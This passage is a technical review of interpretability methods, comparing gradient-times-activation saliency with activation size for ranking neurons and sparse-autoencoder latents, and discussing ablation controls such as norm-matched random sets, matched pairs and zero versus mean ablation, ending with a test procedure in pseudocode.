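In a second example, the prompt quotes John as wanting to be alone and asks how he feels. Ranking by the product and ranking by ablation effect gave the same top two latents, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Several of the most active latents responded to the start of the text. Excluding those, the activation ranking had the same latent in first place, but its second and third latents responded to the phrase "want to be" and the word "alone".

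Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other choices of the alternative answer, the latents ranked highest by the product and the ablation effect were sometimes broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the highest-ranked latents mainly reflected the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps. In their case studies, the product correlated with the ablation effect at 0.8, which makes it a good estimate but well short of exact. The counts of three and eight come from a single prompt, so they don't establish how large the difference usually is.

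#### Removing whole sets of latents

Shu and colleagues ran the comparison on many prompts and removed several latents together. They took the latents from their two lists, one ranked by average activation and the other by GradSAE, their name for the average product. They used only questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For each question, they set the highest-ranked latents to zero at every token and checked whether the answer still matched the reference exactly:

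| Latents set to zero | Exact matches, chosen by activation | Exact matches, chosen by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing ten latents chosen by the product did slightly more damage than removing about 51 chosen by activation. Zeroing only the lowest-ranked latent left accuracy at 100%, so the damage doesn't come from running the model through the autoencoder.

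These results are from layer 9. At layers 20 and 31, zeroing about 51 latents chosen by activation left accuracy at 73.8% and 69.5%, while zeroing the same number chosen by the product left it at 9.1% and 6.5%. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy was 80.0% after zeroing ten latents chosen by activation and 58.1% after zeroing ten chosen by the product.

Larger activations can't explain why ablating the product's top ten latents does more damage. The top ten latents by activation have the largest total average activation of any ten, so ablating the product's ten removes no more activation, yet the model gets far more answers wrong. Unless the latents' decoder directions differ a lot in length, the product selects latents that affect the answers more per unit of activation.

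Part of the gap may come from the sign of the gradient rather than its size. The product list holds only latents that raise the score of the correct answer, while the activation list can also include latents that lower it, and ablating those helps the model. One could separate the effects of sign and size by ablating the most active latents among those with positive products. If this did nearly as much damage as ablating the product list, the gradient would matter mainly for its sign.

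The gradient ranking also uses the answer, while the activation baseline uses only the prompt. Shu and colleagues computed the gradient for the answer to each question and then tested the chosen latents on the same question. This advantage is legitimate, since the gradient is meant to use the answer, but the test can't show whether those latents also matter for other questions.

### Statistics, probes and measured effects

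Guo and colleagues tested whether the statistics that researchers use to find interesting latents predict the effects of intervening on those latents. They studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one autoencoder at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, completing word pairs and adding numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

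The main comparison is between gradients and probes. A probe here is a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the model's state at the last token, measured along the latent's direction. Guo and colleagues fitted it only across prompts with the same answer and length, because otherwise it would mostly pick up differences between answers and prompt lengths.

They then set single latents to zero at every token except the first and compared the measured change with each prediction:

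| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe gets the sign right less than half of the time, which is worse than random guessing, mostly because it uses only the last token, where many latents are inactive. For those latents, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. The low percentages therefore don't mean that the probe tends to predict the opposite direction.

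The gradient gets the sign of the effect right almost everywhere, but it predicts the size much less well in the Gemma models, with correlations of about 0.6. In those models, a researcher could use the gradient to tell whether a latent raises or lowers the output, but would need ablations to rank the latents correctly.

#### The covariance between activation and gradient

Guo and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the estimate loses without this covariance by replacing each prompt's gradient with the average gradient over similar prompts. The average error in the predicted effects about doubled in GPT-2, from 0.026 to 0.054, and more than tripled in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.009 to 0.032. In the two Gemma models, it rose by about 19% and 11%.

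Including the covariance also reversed the sign of the predicted effect for 26% of the selected latents in GPT-2, 17% and 18% in the Gemma models, and 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, though the last figure comes from only 23 cases. A ranking that multiplies average activation by average gradient would therefore give a substantial minority of latents the wrong sign.

#### How far the estimate holds

Guo and colleagues pushed the model's state along a latent's direction at the last token by increasing amounts to find where the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. The estimate was almost exact for very small pushes. When the push equaled the latent's maximum activation on the test prompts, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the latents they had selected with a statistical importance test, depending on the model. At five times that maximum, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

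Setting a latent to zero changes its activation at each token by no more than its maximum activation. Single-latent ablations therefore stay within the range where the estimate is usually reasonable, which helps explain the high sign agreement. Steering a model by adding large multiples of a latent's direction often goes beyond that range.

The ranking deteriorates in the same way as pushes grow. Twenty-eight combinations of model and task had at least two candidate latents. With pushes of one standard deviation, gradients identified the latent with the largest response per unit of push in all 28. The count fell to 16 with pushes of one maximum activation and to 5 with pushes of five times the maximum, not much better than the 3.3 expected from random choice.

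#### No ranking by activation size

None of the competing methods in this work ranks latents by activation size. In the largest comparison, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task with each of six methods: the gradient estimate, correlation with the output, a rank test, the difference in mean activation between prompts with high and low outputs, the probe's coefficient, and the statistical importance test. They then zeroed each set on prompts they held out from the gradient-based selection.

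The sets chosen by the gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than the sets chosen by difference in means in 24 combinations and by the importance test in 23, although the overall advantage over the importance test was not statistically significant.

All of the competing scores measure how a latent's activation varies with the output from prompt to prompt. A latent can correlate perfectly with the output even if its activation is close to zero, and removing such a latent does almost nothing. Ablating the sets chosen by probe coefficient removed the least from the model's state, as one would expect if their latents rarely fire. Their average effect in GPT-2 was 0.013 standard deviations, compared with 0.467 for the sets chosen by the gradient. Sets of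 the most active latents might also have beaten the probe sets easily. These results are good evidence against using correlations to choose latents for ablation, but they don't show how much of the gradient's advantage a ranking by activation would have shared.

One example does bear on activation size. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Zeroing one latent changed the model's state about four times as much as zeroing another, but it raised the probability only to 0.353, while zeroing the other raised it to 0.403. The gradient estimate was close to both results. Ranking the two latents by the size of the change would have put them in the wrong order. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, under a rule that required the gradient's set to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common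 it is.

### Why zero ablation favours gradient × activation

All of these comparisons can be criticized as circular, because setting units to zero measures the quantity that gradient × activation was designed to estimate. In a network that is linear after the scored layer, the correlation between the estimate and the measured effect would be exactly 1, whatever the model computes. A high correlation shows that the network is nearly linear between the units' original activations and zero, but not that the highest-ranked units are important in any broader sense.

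Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that their test "artifactually" favours gradient × activation, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. They therefore don't treat its result of 0.92 as evidence that it is better than conductance, at 0.79. They use the test only to distinguish these two scores from activation and internal influence.

As in the deletion tests of Picard and colleagues, the replacement value can decide which score wins. Here are three units in a linear model:

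| Unit | Activation | Mean activation | Gradient | Loss from zeroing | Loss from setting to the mean | Gain from adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Setting units to zero gives the order X, Y, Z, which gradient × activation predicts perfectly. Setting them to their means gives Y, Z, X, which the gradient times the distance from the mean predicts best. Adding 1 to each unit gives Z, Y, X, which is the order of the plain gradients. If the model is close to linear, using only zero ablation therefore determines in advance that gradient × activation will be the best predictor.

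#### Evidence that survives the objection

The circularity objection doesn't apply to the results for activation alone, because the correlation between activation and the measured effect of removal involves no gradient. The true effect of removing a unit is its activation times the average slope between that activation and zero. If those slopes were about the same for all units, activation would predict the effects almost perfectly and gradients would be unnecessary.

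Ranking by activation size has an advantage under zero ablation. In the table, sorting X, Y and Z by activation also gives the right order for zeroing. Even so, Molchanov and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.65 within layers in 2016. The average slopes must therefore differ a good deal between channels, and a score that ignores them will often get the order wrong.

The product can also be inaccurate, because the gradient at the unit's present value may be far from the average slope between zero and that value. For example, if the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y = 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the product is 1.1, but setting y to zero lowers the output by only 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a similar case, although they place y just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the product is correct. The correlation between the product and the measured effects shows how well the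 approximation works. In the real networks, it ranged from close to 0 to almost 1, depending on the network, the layer and how the researchers combined layers.

The circularity is harmless for some purposes. Engineers who prune a network set channels to zero, and people who want to suppress a behaviour may switch off latents, so for them the best score is the one that predicts the effect of doing so. The circularity is a problem when researchers conclude that the units whose removal changes the output most are how the model does the task.

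#### Tests without zeroing

Two of the experiments include a test that goes beyond zeroing. Dhamdhere and colleagues took groups of five ImageNet classes and used each score to pick the filters that seemed most important for those classes. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of the chosen filters alone. Averaged over four groups, its accuracy was:

| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
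|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

This test sets no filter to zero, and gradient × activation still does much better than activation. But it loses first place to conductance, as one would expect if zero ablation had inflated its results. For five kinds of boats and ships, however, five filters chosen by activation gave 37.8%, compared with 32.9% for gradient × activation, although the test set was small enough for this difference to be chance.

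The classifier test also has a weakness, because a filter can help distinguish the classes even if the original network makes little use of it. An activation ranking tends to choose filters that are active on every photograph, which are useless for telling classes apart. The results therefore show that the gradient helps to find filters specific to a class, but not that it helps to find the filters the network relies on.

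Shu and colleagues also transplanted latents between questions about the same passage. They zeroed the top latents for one question, inserted the top latents and their values from another, and checked whether the model now answered the other question. With ten latents, this worked 8.0% of the time for latents chosen by the product and 4.6% for latents chosen by activation. With one latent, the figures were 4.6% and 4.2%. The difference agrees with the ablation results, but the success rates are low, and the procedure still begins with zeroing latents.

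Neither test controls for how much each ranking changes the model's state. Guo and colleagues partly corrected for this by dividing each set's effect by the length of the change it caused. The sets chosen by the gradient kept their advantage over those chosen by correlation, rank test and probe coefficient in every model. But dividing by length assumes that the effect grows in proportion to length, which is not true of a nonlinear network. Comparing sets whose removal causes changes of equal length avoids that assumption.

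## Ablation designs that hold activation size fixed

Zeroing a unit with an activation of 100 changes the network's state more than zeroing one with an activation of 1, so a large effect may show only that the ablation removed a large activation. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how the effect of ablating a single unit depends on its activation. They zeroed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each ImageNet photograph. If activation made no difference, the 10% of photographs that activated a channel most strongly would account for 10% of its total effect. On average they accounted for 31%, with 12% in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

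To separate size from importance, it helps to look at the vector that an ablation subtracts from the layer's state. For a sparse autoencoder latent, this is the activation times the decoder direction, and for a neuron it is the activation times the outgoing weights. Call its length the edit length. To first order,

loss in output ≈ edit length × length of the layer's gradient × cosine of the angle between edit and gradient

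All units in one layer at one token position share the same layer gradient. If two ablations there have the same edit length, their first-order effects can differ only because of the angle. Here are three latents in a linear model:

| Latent | Activation | Length of decoder direction | Gradient | Loss from zeroing | Edit length | Loss per unit of edit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
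| K | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| L | 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |

Zeroing J has a larger effect than zeroing K, but J's edit is four times as long, and K has three times the effect per unit of length. The edits to J and L are equally long, so only the gradient can explain why J's effect is five times as large as L's.

### Norm-matched random sets

A norm-matched control compares the selected units with random sets whose removal subtracts a vector of the same length. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether a language model relies on the same SAE latents when it answers directly as when it first writes out its reasoning (chain of thought). They ran five models both ways and found the latents that were active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed these shared latents from the direct run and measured how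 far the probability of the model's answer fell.

Their control works like this:

1. Add up the contributions of the shared latents and measure the length of the resulting vector.
2. Put the latents that were active only in the direct run in random order.
3. Add these latents to a set one at a time until the length of their summed contribution is within a chosen tolerance of the target.
4. Remove this set instead of the shared latents and record the fall in probability.

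The procedure measures the length of the sum because contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. Two contributions with lengths of 3 and 4 add up to a vector of length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are perpendicular, and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Removing the shared latents lowered the probability of the answer by roughly 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the model and dataset. The norm-matched sets lowered it by 0.017 to 0.173. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the random sets as close to zero, which is fair for the lower end of that range but not for the upper end. They also removed the most active latents, taking as many as there were shared ones. The table gives average numbers of latents and falls in probability for three of the models on LogiQA (logic questions) and GSM8K (mathematics problems):

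| Model and dataset | Shared latents | Latents available for the control | Fall, norm-matched set | Fall, most active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 13.4 | 4.2 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 56.7 | 36.4 | 0.052 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 61.0 | 39.0 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 10.2 | 8.4 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 24.9 | 47.2 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
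| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.066 | 0.188 |

The control may not have reached the target length in Llama. If all contributions were perpendicular and equally long, removing 4.2 latents would subtract a vector only 56% as long as removing 13.4. Another control removed as many unshared latents as there were shared ones, which in Llama must usually have meant removing all the unshared ones. On LogiQA, this control lowered the probability by 0.068, almost the same as the norm-matched sets did, as we would expect if those sets had also included nearly every available latent. The GSM8K results for Gemma and Qwen are better evidence because the control had about twice as many latents available as it had to match.

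Removing the most active latents had only a marginally larger effect than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that reuse between the two runs matters as much as activation size. But the two sets overlap heavily. In Llama on LogiQA, each set holds 13.4 of the 17.6 active latents, so they must have at least 9 in common on average. The norm-matched sets show that norm alone doesn't produce the effect. Testing whether activation size identifies the important latents as well as reuse does would require comparing weakly active shared latents with strongly active unshared ones.

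#### How many random sets

A handful of random neuron sets is not enough for a baseline, because removing a few of them can do very large damage. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) removed neurons associated with 16 linguistic constructs and compared the damage with that from removing random sets. In the two later stages of training, a few random sets included neurons that the model depended on heavily. The spread of the random results kept growing with more draws, so the paper reports the difference from the random average without scaling it by the spread.

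The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. If the selected set does more damage than all N random sets, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), the smallest possible, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.0031 for 320. With 16 constructs, the strictest threshold in a standard correction for multiple tests is 0.05/16 = 0.003125, so the 320 sets in this experiment were just enough to meet it. Eight of the 16 constructs passed at the end of training.

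#### Equal length is not equal strength

Two edits of equal length can have different effects for reasons unrelated to what the units represent. Suppose the layer's state is (3, 4) and a normalisation layer divides it by its length, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6. Subtracting (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, halves the state and leaves the normalised vector unchanged. Subtracting (−2, 1.5), which also has length 2.5, gives (5, 2.5) and raises the first normalised coordinate to 0.89.

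Some controls also look norm-matched when they are not. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared removing the component of a model's state along a concept's direction with removing the component along random directions. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66% on average, about 2,550 times the median for a random direction. Every direction had a length of 1, but the edits differed in length because the separation has almost no component along a random direction. In a space of d dimensions, removing a random direction removes about 1/d of the squared length of a given vector. With 4,000 dimensions, this alone would make the ratio 0.66 × 4,000 = 2,640. The comparison confirms that the concept direction contains the concept, but it doesn't show that an equally long edit in another direction would have reduced the separation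 less.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs hold activation size nearly fixed when comparing single units. For each unit near the top of the saliency ranking, a researcher picks a unit from the same layer with a similar activation but a low score, ablates each of them alone and compares the effects. The scores within a pair differ almost entirely because of the gradient, so the comparison tests whether the gradient adds accurate information beyond activation size. If the gradients were noise, ablating either unit would have the same effect on average.

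*PhysSAE* (2026) gives an explicit matching rule for the latents of networks that solve physics equations. For each selected latent, it picks the ten other latents with the smallest value of

|difference in mean activation| + |difference in decoder length|

The edit length is the activation times the decoder length, so a matching score that adds the differences in these two quantities can choose the wrong partner. Suppose the selected latent has an activation of 10 and a decoder length of 1, which gives an edit length of 10. A candidate with an activation of 10.5 and a decoder length of 1 has a matching score of 0.5 and an edit length of 10.5. A candidate with an activation of 10 and a decoder length of 1.4 has a better score, 0.4, but an edit length of 14. Matching on the product avoids this. The match should also use activations from the inputs being ablated, because a rarely active latent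 can have a low mean activation and still be very active on some of them.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* applied the design on a large scale.

The 2026 paper paired each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar activation from the same autoencoder, and measured all of them at the same positions. In Gemma-2-2B, with 2,626 pairs for one type of autoencoder and 4,574 for another, ablating the single-token latents did more damage. The effect size, which is 1 if the single-token latent does more damage in every pair and 0 if neither latent tends to do more, was between 0.56 and 0.70. It rose from 0.27–0.43 for the quarter of latents with the smallest activations to 0.69–0.83 for the quarter with the largest. This increase fits the first-order formula, since a longer edit magnifies any difference in angle. The single-token latents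 were not chosen by a gradient score, so the result supports the matching method rather than any saliency ranking.

The conclusion can depend on which measure of size the pairs are matched on. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that ablating one attention head in Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of similar size. Matching on activation alone left most of the difference in damage because a head with larger output weights changes the model's state more for the same activation. Matching on the length of the vector that each head adds to the state would account for both activation and output weights.

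The largest units, such as the massive activations in transformers, may have no other unit of similar size to be matched with. A researcher then has to leave them out, so the result does not cover the part of the ranking where activation size matters most.

### Dividing by edit length and pushing by a fixed amount

A simpler approach, which needs no control units, is to zero each unit as usual and divide the effect by the edit length, as Guo and colleagues did for sets of latents. In a linear model, the result is the gradient divided by the length of the unit's direction, shown in the last column of the table of J, K and L. Unlike the plain gradient, this quantity does not depend on a ReLU unit's arbitrary scale.

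In a nonlinear model, dividing the ablation effect by the edit length can leave part of the size effect in place or overcorrect for it. Suppose two units each contribute min(y, 10) to the output, with y = 50 for one and y = 5 for the other. Zeroing them lowers the output by 10 and 5, so the effects per unit of length are 0.2 and 1, and the larger unit ranks lower even though both contribute through the same function. If each contributes max(y − 8, 0) instead, zeroing them lowers the output by 42 and 0, so the effects per unit of length are 0.84 and 0, and the larger unit still ranks higher. Division also magnifies measurement error when edits are very short. An error of 0.001 in the measured output becomes 0.1 after division by an edit length of 0.01.

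Fixed-size pushes remove the unit's activation from the calculation. The researcher scales each unit's direction to length 1, adds the same multiple of it to the layer's state, and records the change in output. This measures only sensitivity, so a ranking by gradient times activation that does badly on this test may still be right about contributions.

The main weakness of pushes is that someone has to choose their size, and the ranking of the latents can change as the pushes grow. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation instead because it has no strength to tune. A push can also activate a unit that is off on a given input, so the result shows what the unit could do rather than its actual effect on that input.

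#### Random directions as a control

A large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so researchers compare pushes along a unit's direction with random pushes of the same length. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly suppressing several latents together made placeholder text appear in 4 of 12 responses to a recipe prompt, compared with 2 of 400 for random pushes of equal length. In a Gemma model, amplifying latents together degraded 58% of responses, compared with 1.7% for random directions. The joint push in the Gemma test had a nominal strength of 200, but the sum of the latents' directions had a length of 1.724, so the random pushes needed a strength of 345 to match it.

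Random directions are a weak control, however. In Gemma-2-2B, where the state has 2,304 coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent with a cosine of 0.1 would have about five times the first-order effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that 69% to 85% of random directions, depending on the layer, had no distinct effect on a model's persona, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents. But the latents had gone through a filtering step that the random directions had not, which probably widened the gap. Directions of low-saliency latents from the same autoencoder would be a stricter and more informative control.

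### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

The replacement value also determines the edit length. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE latent because it means the latent is inactive. For other units zero is arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. The usual alternatives are the unit's mean activation and its value on another input (resampling). Some researchers use the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

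For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change in activation follows from the definition of variance:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Typical change if μ = 300, σ = 5 | Typical change if μ = 2, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 300 | 10.2 |
| Mean | σ² | 5 | 10 |
| Value from an unrelated input | 2σ² | 7.1 | 14.1 |

Zero ablation changes the first unit's activation far more than the second's, while the other two methods change the second's more. Mean ablation therefore makes the largest changes to the units whose activations vary most.

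In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) explain that replacing a neuron's output with a constant c has the same effect as deleting the neuron and adding w·c to the next layer's bias, where w is the weight connecting the neuron to that layer. Mean ablation thus removes the neuron but keeps its average contribution, while zero ablation removes both. In small image classifiers, they found that which method did less damage depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they removed the neurons.

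#### The syntax study

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. They used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each phenomenon, they took half of the pairs and selected the 1% of units whose activation magnitudes differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated these units and tested on the other half how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

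| Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Ablating the selected units had about the same effect under both replacements, but the gap between that effect and the effect of ablating random units shrank by two thirds. In five of the seven models, the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated across phenomena at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

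The very high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every ablated unit to the average activation across all units in all layers, rather than to that unit's own mean. In the five models with high correlations, this average had an absolute value between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, so mean ablation was practically the same as zero ablation. In GPT2-XL, the average was often far from zero, and the results of the two methods diverged.

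This also suggests why ablating random units became so much more damaging. In the five models where the two replacements nearly coincide, random ablation should do about the same damage either way. The average damage over all seven models rose by 4.14 points, so the other two models would have to account for an increase of about 29 points between them. Setting a unit to a network-wide average can push it further from its normal value than setting it to zero would. Using a separate mean for each unit would avoid this, but the experiment does not show how well the selected units would do under that replacement.

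#### The circuit study

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is more informative about the choice between zero and the mean, because it computed a separate mean for each unit and token position. It covers six tasks and five models. For each task, the circuit consisted of units that ranked in the top 10% by attribution on at least half of the examples. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between attention layers) or individual neurons, and two attribution methods selected them. The measure of importance is the extra accuracy lost when one ablates the circuit instead of random units of the same number and type, as a share of the original accuracy:

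| Circuit | Importance, zero | Importance, mean | Correlation of accuracy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Components, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Relevance patching replaces the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The correlations are between the losses across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit.

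The averages barely change under mean ablation, so the circuits' importance does not come mainly from replacing activations with zero. Agreement is lower for neurons, and some individual results change more than the averages do. In the two Llama models, the importance of the neurons found by relevance patching fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. Mean ablation also made the neuron circuits look more specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, zero-ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than zero-ablating another task's circuit. Under mean ablation, the difference was 36.1 points.

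The high correlation for components may partly reflect how much of the model the circuits contain. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of components by integrated gradients included an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many blocks is likely to ruin the model's answers, whatever replaces them. The random controls match the number and type of units but not their activation size, so the results with either replacement don't establish how much of the remaining advantage comes from larger edits.

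#### Values from another input

Resampling has the advantage of giving each unit a value it takes on some real input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with zero and mean ablation for the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive attribution in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. With all three methods, ablating the neurons selected for one domain's tasks hurt that domain more than ablating neurons selected for other domains. Resampling lowered accuracy the most, because the replacement values came from an input with a different answer and steered the model towards that answer. The damage therefore came from both removing correct information and adding false information. Drawing the values from an unrelated input would reduce the second effect, but would still change activations about 1.4 times as much as mean ablation.

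### Unfamiliar states

Any of these replacements can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Even when each resampled value is normal for its unit, the combination may not be. The output may then change because later layers respond unpredictably to the unusual state, not because they depend on the information that was removed. Larger changes to the activations usually carry a greater risk of this, which also raises the measured importance of units with large activations.

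Picard and colleagues studied the problem in deletion tests on images, where the fill value can change which attribution method ranks first. They measured how much information each fill removed by how far it lowered the class scores, and how unusual the altered images were by their distance from the nearest ordinary image in the classifier's internal representation. No existing fill did well on both measures, and the fills that removed the most information also produced the most unusual images.

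They also found a problem with the insertion test, which starts from an image containing only the fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The order of the attribution methods was much more stable across fills than in the deletion test. But 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Methods score well on the insertion test if they make the image look normal again in as few steps as possible, whatever the fill. Agreement between results from different replacement values, including zero and the mean, is therefore not enough to show that an ablation measures importance.

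Picard and colleagues propose a fill image computed for each model to bring the features in its second-to-last layer to zero. This fill improved the balance between removing information and keeping images normal. For hidden units, matching edit lengths doesn't solve the problem, because the state varies more in some directions than in others. An edit of length 5 is ordinary in a direction where the state's standard deviation is 5, but it is 50 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 0.1. Researchers can check for this by measuring each edit in standard deviations along its own direction and comparing the selected units with the controls on that scale too.

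### Compensation by other units

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance if other units do the same job. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, and both are 5. Zeroing either one alone changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the output by 5. In a matched-pair comparison, each of these units would look unimportant next to a unit that has the same activation but that no other unit can replace.

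Most networks have more neurons than they need, so removing one often has a negligible effect, while removing many can do more damage than the sum of the single effects. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively. The same method works with norm-matched controls. The researcher ablates the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 units of a ranking and, at each step, draws new random sets whose edit length matches that of the ranked units.

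Larger sets are also a problem, because removing that many random units does serious damage too. In the syntax study, zeroing the top 0.5% of units reduced accuracy by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17 and 12.72 points, so the selected units had lost most of their relative advantage. The set size at which this happens varies by model and task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost all accuracy on four benchmarks only when random removal approached 10% of its neurons. A ranking comparison is most informative at set sizes where removing random sets with the same edit length leaves most of the model's performance intact.

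## A test procedure worked through on one ranking

Ablation needs a separate run for every unit, so it takes much more compute than the other tests for activation size. It makes sense to run the other tests first and use their results to decide which units to ablate.

### The steps in order of cost

1. Fix the question and the baseline. Choose the output, the layer, the token positions and the baseline, and use the same baseline for scoring and for ablation. Split the inputs at random into a selection set and a test set.
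2. Compute both rankings within one layer. On the selection set, average each unit's gradient times its distance from the baseline, and rank the units by the absolute value of that average. Then rank the same units by edit length, which takes the place of raw activation because it doesn't depend on a unit's arbitrary scale. Leave out inactive units.
3. Compare the two rankings by Spearman's coefficient and top-k overlap.
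4. Add shuffled-gradient rankings. Reassign the gradients among the units at random, recompute the scores, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Ablate units one at a time on the test set. Correlate the measured effects with the saliency ranking, the activation ranking and the shuffled rankings.
6. Repeat the comparison with activation size matched, so that a larger edit can't explain a larger effect.
7. Report the uncertainty over inputs and random seeds.

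In pseudocode:

```
choose output, layer, positions, baseline b
split inputs into SELECT and TEST

on SELECT, for each active unit u:
    size[u]     = mean |a[u] - b[u]| * length of u's direction
    saliency[u] = | mean of (a[u] - b[u]) * g[u] |
report spearman(saliency, size)

repeat 1000 times:
    reassign gradients (per unit of direction length) at random
    save the new scores as one shuffled ranking

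on TEST, for each sampled unit u:
    effect[u] = | mean of (output - output with a[u] set to b[u]) |
report spearman(effect, saliency), spearman(effect, size)
report spearman(effect, each shuffled ranking)
report partial(effect, saliency, given size)
compare effects in pairs with equal size and unequal saliency

resample inputs within SELECT and TEST, change seeds, repeat
report an interval for every number
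```

The first step should specify the token position because it can greatly change the result. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B at several tokens each. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67% of the variance in the measured effects. Researchers usually measure a latent at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Even among latents that two of Google's published autoencoders encode almost identically, the most active token was the same for at most about 60%.

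If ablating every unit would take too much compute, one can ablate a random sample from the whole activation ranking. A sample of only the top units would leave out the many units that rank low in both rankings, so it couldn't show how well either ranking separates important units from unimportant ones.

#### Checking the ablation itself

Ablation code can easily remove the wrong thing, as Huang (2026) found in existing code for GPT-2 in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes the heads. The code zeroed a slice of the result after this mixing, which removed a bit of every head instead of the whole of one. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.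 A simple test for this error checks that the ablation zeros the chosen head's slice of the input to the mixing matrix and leaves the rest of that input unchanged.

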